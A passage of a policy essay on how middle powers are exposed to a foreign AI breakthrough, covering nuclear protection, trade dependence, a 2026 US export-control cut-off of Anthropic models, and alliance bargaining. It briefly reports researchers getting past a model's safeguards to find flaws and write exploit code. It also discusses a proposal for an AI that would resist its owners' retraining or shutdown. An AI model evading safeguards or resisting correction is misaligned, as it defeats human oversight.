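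Goldstein and Salib show that an ally's nuclear weapons give only partial protection. American nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States and a nuclear threat would not have been credible. They expect that if China won the race to AGI, American nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion of American territory but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A superpower with AGI could leave every rival's nuclear arsenal intact and still win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers support opposing sides without fighting each other directly.

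The Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States and disputes with China over the South China Sea, would then be far more exposed to a Chinese breakthrough than the United States would be. An American breakthrough would better protect the Philippines against China but leave it with no means of its own to refuse an American demand. A non-aligned state would have no nuclear guarantee in either case, though it might also have no dispute that gave the leading state a reason to attack.

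## The view that exposure follows economic dependence

A government that controls a technology other countries rely on can hurt them by stopping the supply. On the economic view, a state has most to fear from another's AI breakthrough if it needs the leader's AI and cannot quickly replace it, however far away the leader is. Friendship gives less protection than one might expect, because states tend to buy their most important technology from countries they trust.

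### How trade gives one state power over another

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). One of his main cases was German trade in the 1930s with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. He described two ways in which trade adds to a state's power. Through the supply effect, a state gets goods that make it stronger, such as metals for its armaments. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in an article on interest.co.nz, sees this effect today in stockpiles of rare earths and efforts to make semiconductors at home. Through the influence effect, a state gains power because it could stop trading and hurt its partner more than itself.

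The influence effect depends on how much each side gains from the trade and how hard it would be for each to replace the other. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. A break would have badly damaged Bulgaria's economy and barely affected Germany's. Hirschman also saw that businesses that depend on such trade press their own government to stay on good terms with the larger partner. Dependence can therefore make a state both more exposed and less inclined to balance.

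Hirschman mostly considered states in pairs. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended his argument to whole networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They explain that banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to connect to whichever partner already has the most connections, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs to save money, but a state with legal authority over one can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

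Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977 it served about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access would have struggled to do business abroad. When Washington restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, it could punish foreign firms with no presence in the United States, largely because of America's importance to the financial network.

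A state can exploit its control of a hub only if its laws let it give orders to the companies that run the hub. Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that the United States could watch internet traffic but had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off from it. They also exclude commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, because buyers can go elsewhere.

Frontier AI has few suppliers and very expensive infrastructure. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%. Customers also send AI companies a great deal of information. Anthropic kept customer data for 30 days as a condition of using its Fable 5 model, and said this was to detect misuse. A government with authority over the company might still want to see a month of foreign customers' questions.

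In Boulding's formula, d would then have to measure how easily a state could do without the leader's hub. By that measure, an Australian hospital that runs on American models is close to the United States, while Cuba, some 150 kilometres from Florida, is far away because sanctions largely shut it out of the American market.

### What a cut-off would cost

The time it takes to switch suppliers matters as much as the amount a state buys. Suppose, with invented figures, that State A and State B each have an economy of $1,200 billion a year. AI adds $5 billion a month to each, and each gets 80% of its AI from the same foreign supplier. State A has kept a second supplier under contract and can switch in one month. State B has built the first supplier's models deep into its hospitals, tax offices and power grid, and would need two years. If the supplier cuts them off, each state's loss is:

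loss = s · v · min(T, D)

Here s is the supplier's share of the state's AI, v is the monthly value of all the state's AI, T is the number of months the state needs to switch, and D is the number of months the cut-off lasts. The loss stops when the state has switched or the supply has returned, whichever comes first.

| Length of the cut-off | State A's loss ($ billion) | State B's loss ($ billion) |
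|---|---|---|
| 18 days (0.6 months) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 4 | 24 |
| 2 years | 4 | 96 |

Trade statistics would show the two states as equally dependent, but in a two-year cut-off State B loses 8% of a year's output, while State A loses a third of 1%. In an 18-day cut-off they lose the same amount, because neither has time to switch. A short interruption therefore reveals little about which states are vulnerable to a long one.

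The formula assumes that a state has no substitute for the lost AI until it has switched. If a slightly worse model is available at once and can do 90% of the work, every loss in the table falls by 90%. An AI breakthrough would raise v and leave the next-best model able to do much less of the work, so a state's exposure could rise sharply even if it kept buying from the same supplier.

### The restrictions of April to July 2026

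Most of the few organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April were American. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access, and by mid-May had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without success. The largest American banks had the model before any European bank did. Early access was valuable because it let an organisation repair its software before attackers could find the same flaws. Mythos found 23,019 issues, of which 6,202 were of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

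The White House opposed wider access, so the exclusion was not Anthropic's choice alone. Europe still had some access to such tools, since OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the Commission, businesses and governments. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer quotes, offers the less political explanation that Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record as a tester and the EU's AI Office did not.

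On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from both models. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, writes in *AI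 Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it knows of no earlier American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that several less capable models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, although it adds that the Commerce Department's testers agreed its safeguards were very strong.

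The administration soon signalled that it wanted the models back. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and see the export control lifted "as soon as possible". After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for what it called "certain trusted partners", and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, which The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes as the condition. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

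*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) records how European politicians reacted within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can switch it off. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, treated the matter as a question of defence, because drones and cyber security increasingly depend on the most capable models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

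Similar worries had surfaced outside Europe before the shutdown. A possible coalition of middle powers was a leading topic at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had warned of a world divided between two hegemons. But India used the summit to join Pax Silica, the American-led technology alliance that also includes South Korea, so a country can evidently worry about relying on the United States and still decide to rely on it more.

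Fable 5 had been publicly available for only three days when it disappeared. No hospital could have come to depend on it deeply in that time, and the older models that hospitals had used the week before were still running, so the direct loss was probably small. The politicians were alarmed mainly by the precedent, because foreign users had lost the best available model in an evening, without warning and through no fault of their own.

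### A patron's cut-off as evidence about a rival

The United States is the patron that protects most of Europe, Canada and South Korea. It cut off their access for domestic reasons and was not trying to extract anything from them. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about middle powers, argues in *The Moonshot* (2026), published days after the shutdown, that Washington used export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice, and that it barely considered the effect on its allies. He calls their loss of access "mere collateral damage". India was treated the same way, though the United States is neither its patron nor its rival.

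The episode is good evidence of what a leading state can do. The United States had, for AI models, the kind of legal power that Farrell and Newman thought it lacked for the internet. It could use that power within hours, and allies were not exempt. But it could not shut out foreigners without also shutting out American customers, so carrying out a deliberate threat would harm Americans too. This may change. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider controls that check the nationality of AI users, and once such controls are common, a government could cut off a single country with little harm to its own citizens.

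The evidence about a rival is much weaker. Washington made no demand of any foreign government, so nobody learned what a government would concede to get its access back. A rival would presumably choose a damaging moment and keep the restriction until it got what it wanted. The earlier example suggests that only a long cut-off would separate the vulnerable states from the rest. China's reported halt to rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands, is a better guide to a rival's behaviour, although it concerned a raw material.

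A rival also has fewer customers to cut off. If Japan buys no Chinese AI, China cannot withhold it, however advanced it becomes. Dependence therefore leaves Japan more exposed to an American breakthrough than to a Chinese one. Walt's theory would rank the Chinese breakthrough as the greater threat, because China is nearer and Japan has more reason to doubt its intentions. The two rankings are compatible if dependence measures what a state could do to Japan and intentions measure how likely it is to do it.

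### Lost markets and income

A rival's breakthrough can hurt a country that buys nothing from the rival, because the breakthrough can make the rival's companies more productive. If Chinese AI greatly shortened the time needed to design cars and machine tools, German and Japanese exporters could lose customers in Brazil and Indonesia even if they had never used Chinese AI. A patron's breakthrough would do similar harm, since American companies also compete with German and Japanese ones.

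The value of a short lead depends on how fast the rest of the economy moves. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), Leicht concedes that finding a new material a few months early may matter little if a factory then needs 24 months to make anything from it. A three-month lead is an eighth of that time. If automated factories cut the time to six months, the same lead is half of it, and the leader can apply what it learns from each product to the next one before competitors have started. The leader could also patent its discoveries first.

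Buying the leader's AI would remove much of this disadvantage, if the leader sold it. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to become scarce for three reasons. Developers will hold back models that could help criminals, or that competitors could copy by training on their answers. Computing power is limited, and serving one more customer uses chips that could have served another, unlike selling one more ordinary software licence. And once the US government oversees who gets access, it may use that position in disputes over trade or other matters. Falling prices would not solve the problem, because this year's best model stays expensive even when last year's becomes cheap.

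*The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (2025), by economists at the International Monetary Fund, modelled how the gains from AI would vary with three differences between countries: how much of their economy AI can affect, how well prepared they are to use it, and how much access they have to the data and technology. It found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access narrowed the gap but did not close it. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, projected that the AI market would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. It also calculated that 100 companies, mainly American and Chinese, accounted for 40% of corporate research and development spending worldwide.

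These estimates support the claim that poor countries will gain less, but they are much less informative about a breakthrough. The IMF compares rich countries with poor ones, so it groups Germany and Japan with the United States. Its model also describes AI that spreads through the world economy, not AI that one state keeps to itself.

A state that gains less from AI than another can still grow richer while losing relative power. Suppose two economies start out equal and AI lifts growth to 4% a year in one and 2% in the other. After twenty years the first is about 47% larger than the second, but the second has also grown by almost half. Whether the second state is worse off depends on whether it cares more about its citizens' wealth or its aggregate power, which in Walt's sense is relative. Leicht thinks that if the gap became wide enough, European states could no longer refuse American demands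 for land, resources or military bases. They would then lose autonomy to a patron even without a cut-off.

### The case for owning a frontier model

A state that owned a frontier model could not lose access to it or fall behind for lack of one. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and if the United States is as unpredictable as it was in June, any policy other than building a model is a bet that one of these conditions will turn out to be false. He estimates that building a competitive model would cost about $500 billion over four years.

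| Item | Leicht's estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Spending to keep voters and host regions supportive | 80 |
| Staff, including pay to lure researchers from American companies | 65 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power for the first phase | 25 |
| Purchase of existing AI companies in the member countries | 25 |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | 13 |
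| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Sum of the items | 486–511 |

Leicht offers these figures as order-of-magnitude guesses, and some are rough. For instance, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives, $5–8 million a year each, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. Errors of that size hardly affect the total, which depends mostly on the price of chips. Delay matters more, because he expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months that governments wait. Starting two years late would cost about $900 billion in total.

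No middle power could pay for this alone. Leicht would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea too, but doubts they would reliably join, because each might prefer its own arrangement with Washington. The project would need a single company run by leading researchers, with governments at a distance. He thinks it might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch.

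He dismisses the cheaper option of a "fast follower", a company that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that followers could no longer study and imitate frontier models if Washington restricted them, and that countries would do better to import the models if it didn't. This leaves out temporary restrictions like the one in June, when access closed for less than three weeks and then reopened. A follower's model would be a useful backup in such a case. It would handle most tasks during the interruption, and a country already using it could switch much faster.

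The EU had announced its own plan on 3 June, nine days before the directive. The European Technological Sovereignty Package includes a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. According to Nolan, the package targets €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over a decade. That total is similar to Leicht's, but it amounts to about $49 billion a year spread over semiconductors, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, compared with his $125 billion a year for one project. The Commission has not settled who will pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

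Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and argued that the Commission had weakened its rules on buying European under pressure from Washington. If she is right, this is an example of Hirschman's influence effect, because the EU depended too much on the United States to ignore its objections to a policy meant to reduce that dependence.

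Other writers want something between Leicht's project and the EU's package. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a multinational partnership modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* also uses Airbus as a model, but concedes that the largest companies benefit from their size at every stage, from data to talent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends concentrating on AI for industry and machinery, where American suppliers are less dominant, rather than trying to match the superpowers at everything. It also recommends keeping enough capacity "to avoid dependence becoming subordination".

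Leicht does not expect anyone to build his project. He says no treasury would willingly borrow hundreds of billions for a venture that has no business case and that the United States might try to stop. His earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, warned middle powers against building models at all costs and recommended importing frontier AI from several suppliers, with weaker domestic models in reserve. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises *The Moonshot* but worries that people will use it to argue for doing nothing, because it treats every smaller effort as self-deception. *Import Imperatives* seems the better guide for most governments. In the worked example, a second supplier and a modest domestic model would make State B much more like State A, for a small fraction of $500 billion.

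### Dependence in both directions

The leading state needs things from its customers too. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI systems use. Liberal theorists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye have long argued that dependence in a global economy is usually mutual, and that this makes coercion less effective. Farrell and Newman accept that networks connect everyone but deny that they do so equally. Both claims could be true of AI, where the United States controls the models and a few of its allies control what it needs to make the next ones.

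Leicht would use this to protect the allied project. If Washington stopped selling the project chips, its members would withhold lithography machines and memory. That would directly threaten Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, which has more influence in the White House than a foreign government does. Members could also host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to the companies' models. Cutting off that access would then strand the companies' own investments.

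The two kinds of pressure work at different speeds, however. The June directive took effect the same evening. If ASML stopped deliveries, the chips already in American data centres would keep running, and the shortage would develop over months or years. That could be too late during an AI breakthrough, when a lead of months might matter most. The decision is also not entirely up to the Dutch, because ASML's machines contain American components that Washington can control. Leicht doubts in any case that economic incentives would reliably restrain the current US administration.

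Very few states have such a position. Chatham House notes that even Taiwan, where TSMC is a strategic asset, has to reckon with possible conflict with China, and that nobody knows which companies will be indispensable in the 2030s. A government can't create leverage simply by spending on AI. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* points out that a capability many others also have gives no bargaining power. An ordinary domestic model would make a country safer in a cut-off but would give it nothing to threaten in return. Most African and Latin American states neither have a frontier model nor control a bottleneck, so mutual dependence does little for them, whether the leader is a patron, a rival or neither.

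### Whether a cut-off drives customers away

A supplier that uses its power gives its customers a reason to stop depending on it. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example charges each state $1 billion a month for AI worth $4 billion a month. A six-month cut-off costs the supplier $6 billion in lost sales and costs State B $24 billion, so the threat is credible. But if State B then leaves for good, the supplier loses $12 billion in sales every later year, as well as its influence over State B.

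This objection has some historical support. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. After the 2010 dispute, Japan cut China's share of its rare-earth supply from about 90% to about 60% over roughly a decade. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the June shutdown could similarly give the United States more leverage for a time while encouraging allies to depend on it less. Even before June, Germany, France and the Netherlands had begun moving public-sector systems off Microsoft.

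A patron probably has more to lose in this way than a rival does, because its customers buy from it partly out of trust. But they can leave only if they have an alternative, and the network effects that created the hub make leaving harder. Public AI reports that ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while the assistant from Mistral, France's leading AI company, had reached less than 4% of its home market. Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, are the most likely alternative in the short run.

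Both historical examples also show that states are slow to reduce their dependence. Japan still bought more than half its rare earths from China after ten years of trying, and the EU's data centre plans will take at least five years. If an AI breakthrough happened in that time, the leader would still have most of its customers, and they would need its AI more than before.

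## The view that alliances and intentions decide who is threatened

A country that could attack others, or cut off customers who depend on it, is a threat only if it might choose to do so. France borders Belgium and has enough nuclear weapons to destroy it, but Belgium does not prepare for a French attack. It worries much more about Russia, which is far away. On this view, whether a foreign AI breakthrough is frightening or reassuring depends on who achieves it. If distance no longer protects anyone, governments should pay more attention to the leading country's intentions and to whether it is an ally.

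Perceptions of AI already differ in this way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, had no reason to see the program as a threat.

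In the earlier risk model, m was the chance that a leader in control of its AI would subjugate a particular state. The case for this view is that m is low for the leader's allies and high for its rivals. But an alliance can protect a state only while its patron is able and willing to keep its promises, and an AI breakthrough could change both the patron's ability and its willingness.

### How a rival's breakthrough weakens a guarantee

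If China achieved the breakthrough, Japan would be exposed directly, as China's rival. It would also be exposed indirectly, because it relies on the United States for its defence, and the United States would find Japan harder to defend.

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, describes the fears this would provoke. Abandonment is the danger that an ally will change sides, leave the alliance or fail to help in a crisis. Entrapment is the danger that an ally will drag a state into a conflict over interests the state does not share. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. A firm commitment makes an ally less likely to leave but freer to be reckless. A vague commitment keeps a state out of its ally's quarrels but may leave it without help in its own. Before 1914 Britain kept its commitment to France vague, and French leaders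 could not be sure until the last days of the July crisis that Britain would fight.

The more a state depends on its ally, the more it fears abandonment. A simple condition shows why a rival's breakthrough would make this fear worse. A patron has reason to keep its promise if:

p·V > C

Here p is the chance that it can defend the ally successfully, V is what a successful defence is worth to it, including its reputation with other allies, and C is the cost of fighting. The values in the table are invented.

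| Situation | p | V | C | p·V − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any breakthrough | 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| The rival achieves it | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | −15 |
| The patron achieves it | 0.95 | 50 | 10 | 37.5 |
| The patron achieves it and no longer needs the ally | 0.95 | 10 | 10 | −0.5 |

In the second row the patron is as friendly as before, but it no longer has a good reason to fight. This matters even if the rival never attacks anyone. If the rival and the ally can both work this out, the ally may concede a dispute it would once have contested.

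Something similar happened in the Cold War after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 with a rocket designed to carry a warhead to the United States. Europeans had to ask whether the United States would defend them at the risk of its own cities, and in 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris. France built its own nuclear weapons, although its programme had begun before Sputnik. West Germany relied instead on American troops and a greater say in NATO's nuclear planning. The American guarantee survived, which suggests that a rival's breakthrough can seriously weaken an alliance without ending it.

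An ally that fears abandonment by the United States may try to bind it more closely, for instance by hosting American data centres. That would increase the risk of entrapment, because if China were falling behind and decided to attack the American AI programme, some of the targets would be on the ally's soil. Indonesia has no American security guarantee to lose through a Chinese breakthrough, though it might still be exposed in other ways.

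The last two rows of the table show a breakthrough by the patron. This would make the ally easier to defend, which is the reassuring effect this view emphasises, but it could also make the ally less useful. If the United States could defeat China without bases in Japan or chips from South Korea, it would have less reason to protect either country or consider its wishes.

### Whether a dominant state can make itself trusted

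Patell and Guest, of the research organisations GovAI and IAPS, examine how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. They worry that a state such as China might start a war to stop an American breakthrough, even if a decisive advantage is impossible, because it fears that the United States would use one to threaten its survival. They call such use "trampling" and a credible decision not to do it "restraint".

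A promise of restraint faces two difficulties. Patell and Guest call the first the power-shift problem. The United States has to make its promise while other states can still punish it for breaking its word, but it would have to keep the promise after AI had made it much stronger. Its good behaviour today may only reflect current constraints. A penalty that now seems enormous could also become trivial if AI made the country vastly richer.

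The type-shift problem is that intentions can change. Elections and appointments bring in new people, and the same people may want more once they have the power to take it. An adversary could therefore believe everything the current president says and still worry about the next one. Most models of signalling, however, assume that a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way.

One way to make a promise believable is to attach a cost to it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal.

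| Signal | When the United States pays | What an aggressive government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks the pledge | Make the pledge and break it, unless the penalty exceeds the gains |
| Sunk costs, such as money spent at the outset | Immediately, whatever it does later | Pay, wait and then trample |
| Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a base | Over time, whatever it does later | Pay, wait and then trample |
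| Reducible costs, such as assets held by a third party | Immediately, with a refund for restraint | Forfeit the assets, unless they are worth more than the gains |

Sunk costs fail because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. It would pay any price that a restrained government would pay, so payment reveals nothing. Tying hands and reducible costs can work, because they make trampling less attractive. In Patell and Guest's basic model, both an aggressive and a restrained government will hold back only if:

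m* ≥ V_D

Here m* is the penalty for trampling and V_D is what an aggressive government would gain from it. The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation, which is unlikely to be enough. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a state that dominates the world needs other states' good opinion less.

Another formula describes the type-shift problem. Let r be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c the cost to the adversary of a preventive war, and V_B the harm it would suffer from being trampled. The adversary will refrain from war only if:

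r ≤ c / V_B

If being trampled would be ten times as bad as the war, a chance of more than 10% makes war the better choice. This formula is hard to reconcile with the previous one, because a penalty larger than V_D would restrain even an aggressive government, and a change of government would then make no difference. The type shift is dangerous only if the penalty is too small, or if the new government values domination more than anyone expected.

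Patell and Guest call the alternative to a costly signal a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes trampling impossible or nearly so. The United States might build AI that lacks the dangerous capabilities, or AI that refuses to use them even if its operators insist. This would completely reassure an adversary that believed it, but the difficulties are severe. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Outsiders would have to verify both the known systems and the absence of secret ones. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

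Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter a great deal. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by machines might meet neither condition.

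Patell and Guest also consider more speculative measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, although each side would then try to fool the sensors. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

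Their conclusion depends on what the adversary believes. If the adversary is certain that the United States wants to trample it and will gain a decisive advantage, these measures would probably be insufficient. They are much more promising if the adversary has doubts. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 30% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The combined chance is 7.5%, below the example's 10% threshold for attacking. If the adversary were certain of the first two, the chance would be 30% and it would attack. Restraint is therefore most feasible while the breakthrough still looks uncertain. An adversary that expects to catch up also needs reassurance only for a limited time.

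### From adversaries to allies

Both problems apply to allies. An American breakthrough would remove constraints on how Washington treats both Denmark and China, and American intentions towards allies can change. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member.

Some of the remedies should work better among allies. Breaking a promise to an ally would alarm every other ally, and American voters would probably object to that more than to deceiving China. Allied governments already share secrets, which should make verification easier, and an ally could hold the American chips.

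Denmark, however, will not attack the United States to prevent a breakthrough. Its alternative to trust is to break with its patron, so c becomes the harm it would suffer by doing so. For South Korea this harm would be very great, because it would have to face North Korea and China without American help. If the harm were half as bad as being subjugated by the United States, South Korea would stay in the alliance until the chance of subjugation reached 50%. An ally's loyalty is therefore poor evidence that it trusts its patron, because it may have no better option.

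Allies also have to worry about treatment much milder than a violation of their sovereignty. A patron could demand trade concessions or refuse to sell its best models, and an AI system that would never help invade an ally would not protect against either. Washington's suspension of access in June 2026 harmed allies without violating anyone's sovereignty.

### What allies can offer and threaten

Chatham House describes alignment as one of four strategies for middle powers, along with specialising in part of the supply chain, pooling resources and hedging between suppliers. An aligned state commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for access, security and lower costs. Chatham House's example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of AI data centres. The UAE gave up its hope of full technological independence and used its money,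 energy and location to gain access to advanced models and a place in the American data centre network.

Alignment quickly gives a state better AI than it could build itself, but leaves it few options if its patron's priorities change. The state may have to adopt the patron's standards, and the rival bloc may shut it out of markets and technology. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that one superpower will remain "both willing and able" to provide access. It advises states to get the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending access, and to keep enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems and switch if necessary. They should also bargain before they align, because they will have less to offer afterwards.

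Forethought proposes that democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of Europe, drive a harder bargain with the United States. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence. Under its plan, these democracies would help the United States compete with China by supplying chips and diplomatic and military support. In return, they would insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could also host data centres and buy large stakes in AI companies. If Washington still refused access, they should be willing to turn to China and sell it the chips and chipmaking equipment that they now sell to the United States.

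The second stage is a safeguard in case the United States becomes dominant anyway. Middle powers would use their remaining leverage to have superintelligence designed to refuse to help crush them. In Patell and Guest's terms, this is a foreclosure guarantee for allies. Forethought recognises that a truly binding guarantee would have to survive any American attempt to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its data centres, so people would have to hand over power to it permanently. Verifying such a guarantee would be like predicting who would win a civil war. Forethought also suggests kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access, which is a more violent version of holding chips abroad.

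The first stage relies on the threat to turn to China, which Forethought describes as far outside what governments would currently consider. The threat is least believable from the states with the most to sell. Taiwan would be arming a government that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea would be strengthening a neighbour they fear. The Netherlands is far from China, but it needs American help against Russia. Its government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely at American urging.

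China would also have to offer something better. It might not share its best models. A state that helped China win the race would face the same power-shift and type-shift problems, but with a new patron and no history of alliance. If China were far behind, its AI would be a poor substitute. The threat is therefore most useful when the race is close, but that is also when carrying it out could most help China achieve a breakthrough. Making the threat might even cause the abandonment it was meant to prevent, because Washington has less reason to protect a state it expects to change sides.

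Smaller threats seem more credible. Without changing sides, allies could enforce American export controls less strictly, buy more Chinese AI for ordinary uses or withhold diplomatic support. Washington clearly wants their help with enforcement, since it has made that help part of its main alliance on AI.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers everything from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and frontier models. Its signatories intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect sensitive technology from undue access or control, and coordinate against unfair trade practices. Their only promise about access to AI is to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The declaration does not commit them to defend anyone, and it does not mention China.

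Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, describes the aim more directly in Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026), as an American edge "so steep, so insurmountable that no adversary or competitor can scale it". An ally could take this as a promise of protection or as a description of the power gap that Patell and Guest worry about.

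*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, shows that membership grew quickly. Governments have since signed two more texts, each with a different group of signatories.

| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| *Pax Silica Declaration* | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 |
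| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 on the first day |

The founders of Pax Silica were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By June the members also included India, the EU, the Philippines, Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper. The June statement is broader and less demanding than the original declaration. It supports joint research on energy and minerals, wider access to computing power, and regulation that favours innovation, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

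The November text, reproduced in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), focuses more on security. It defines sensitive technologies partly as those that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. It also covers critical infrastructure, including ports, communications and energy systems, and calls protecting all of this a shared endeavour. Working groups will decide what that means in practice. All seven founders signed on 15 November, together with India, Qatar and the UAE.

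The next day, China's foreign ministry objected to "forming exclusive groupings", according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). The article appeared in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese government. Beijing evidently saw itself as the pact's target, although the text does not name China.

### Balancing, bandwagoning or insurance

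If states join Pax Silica to balance against China, the members should mostly be states that China threatens, and they should be willing to give something up to resist it. Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and the Philippines meet the first condition. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), describes the initiative as cooperation among like-minded countries on AI supply chains. Ragas, in *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, sees a chance for the Philippines to turn economic importance into deeper defence commitments, which would reduce its fear of abandonment. Argentina and Costa Rica are much harder to explain this way, because they have no serious security dispute with China and are on the other side of the Pacific.

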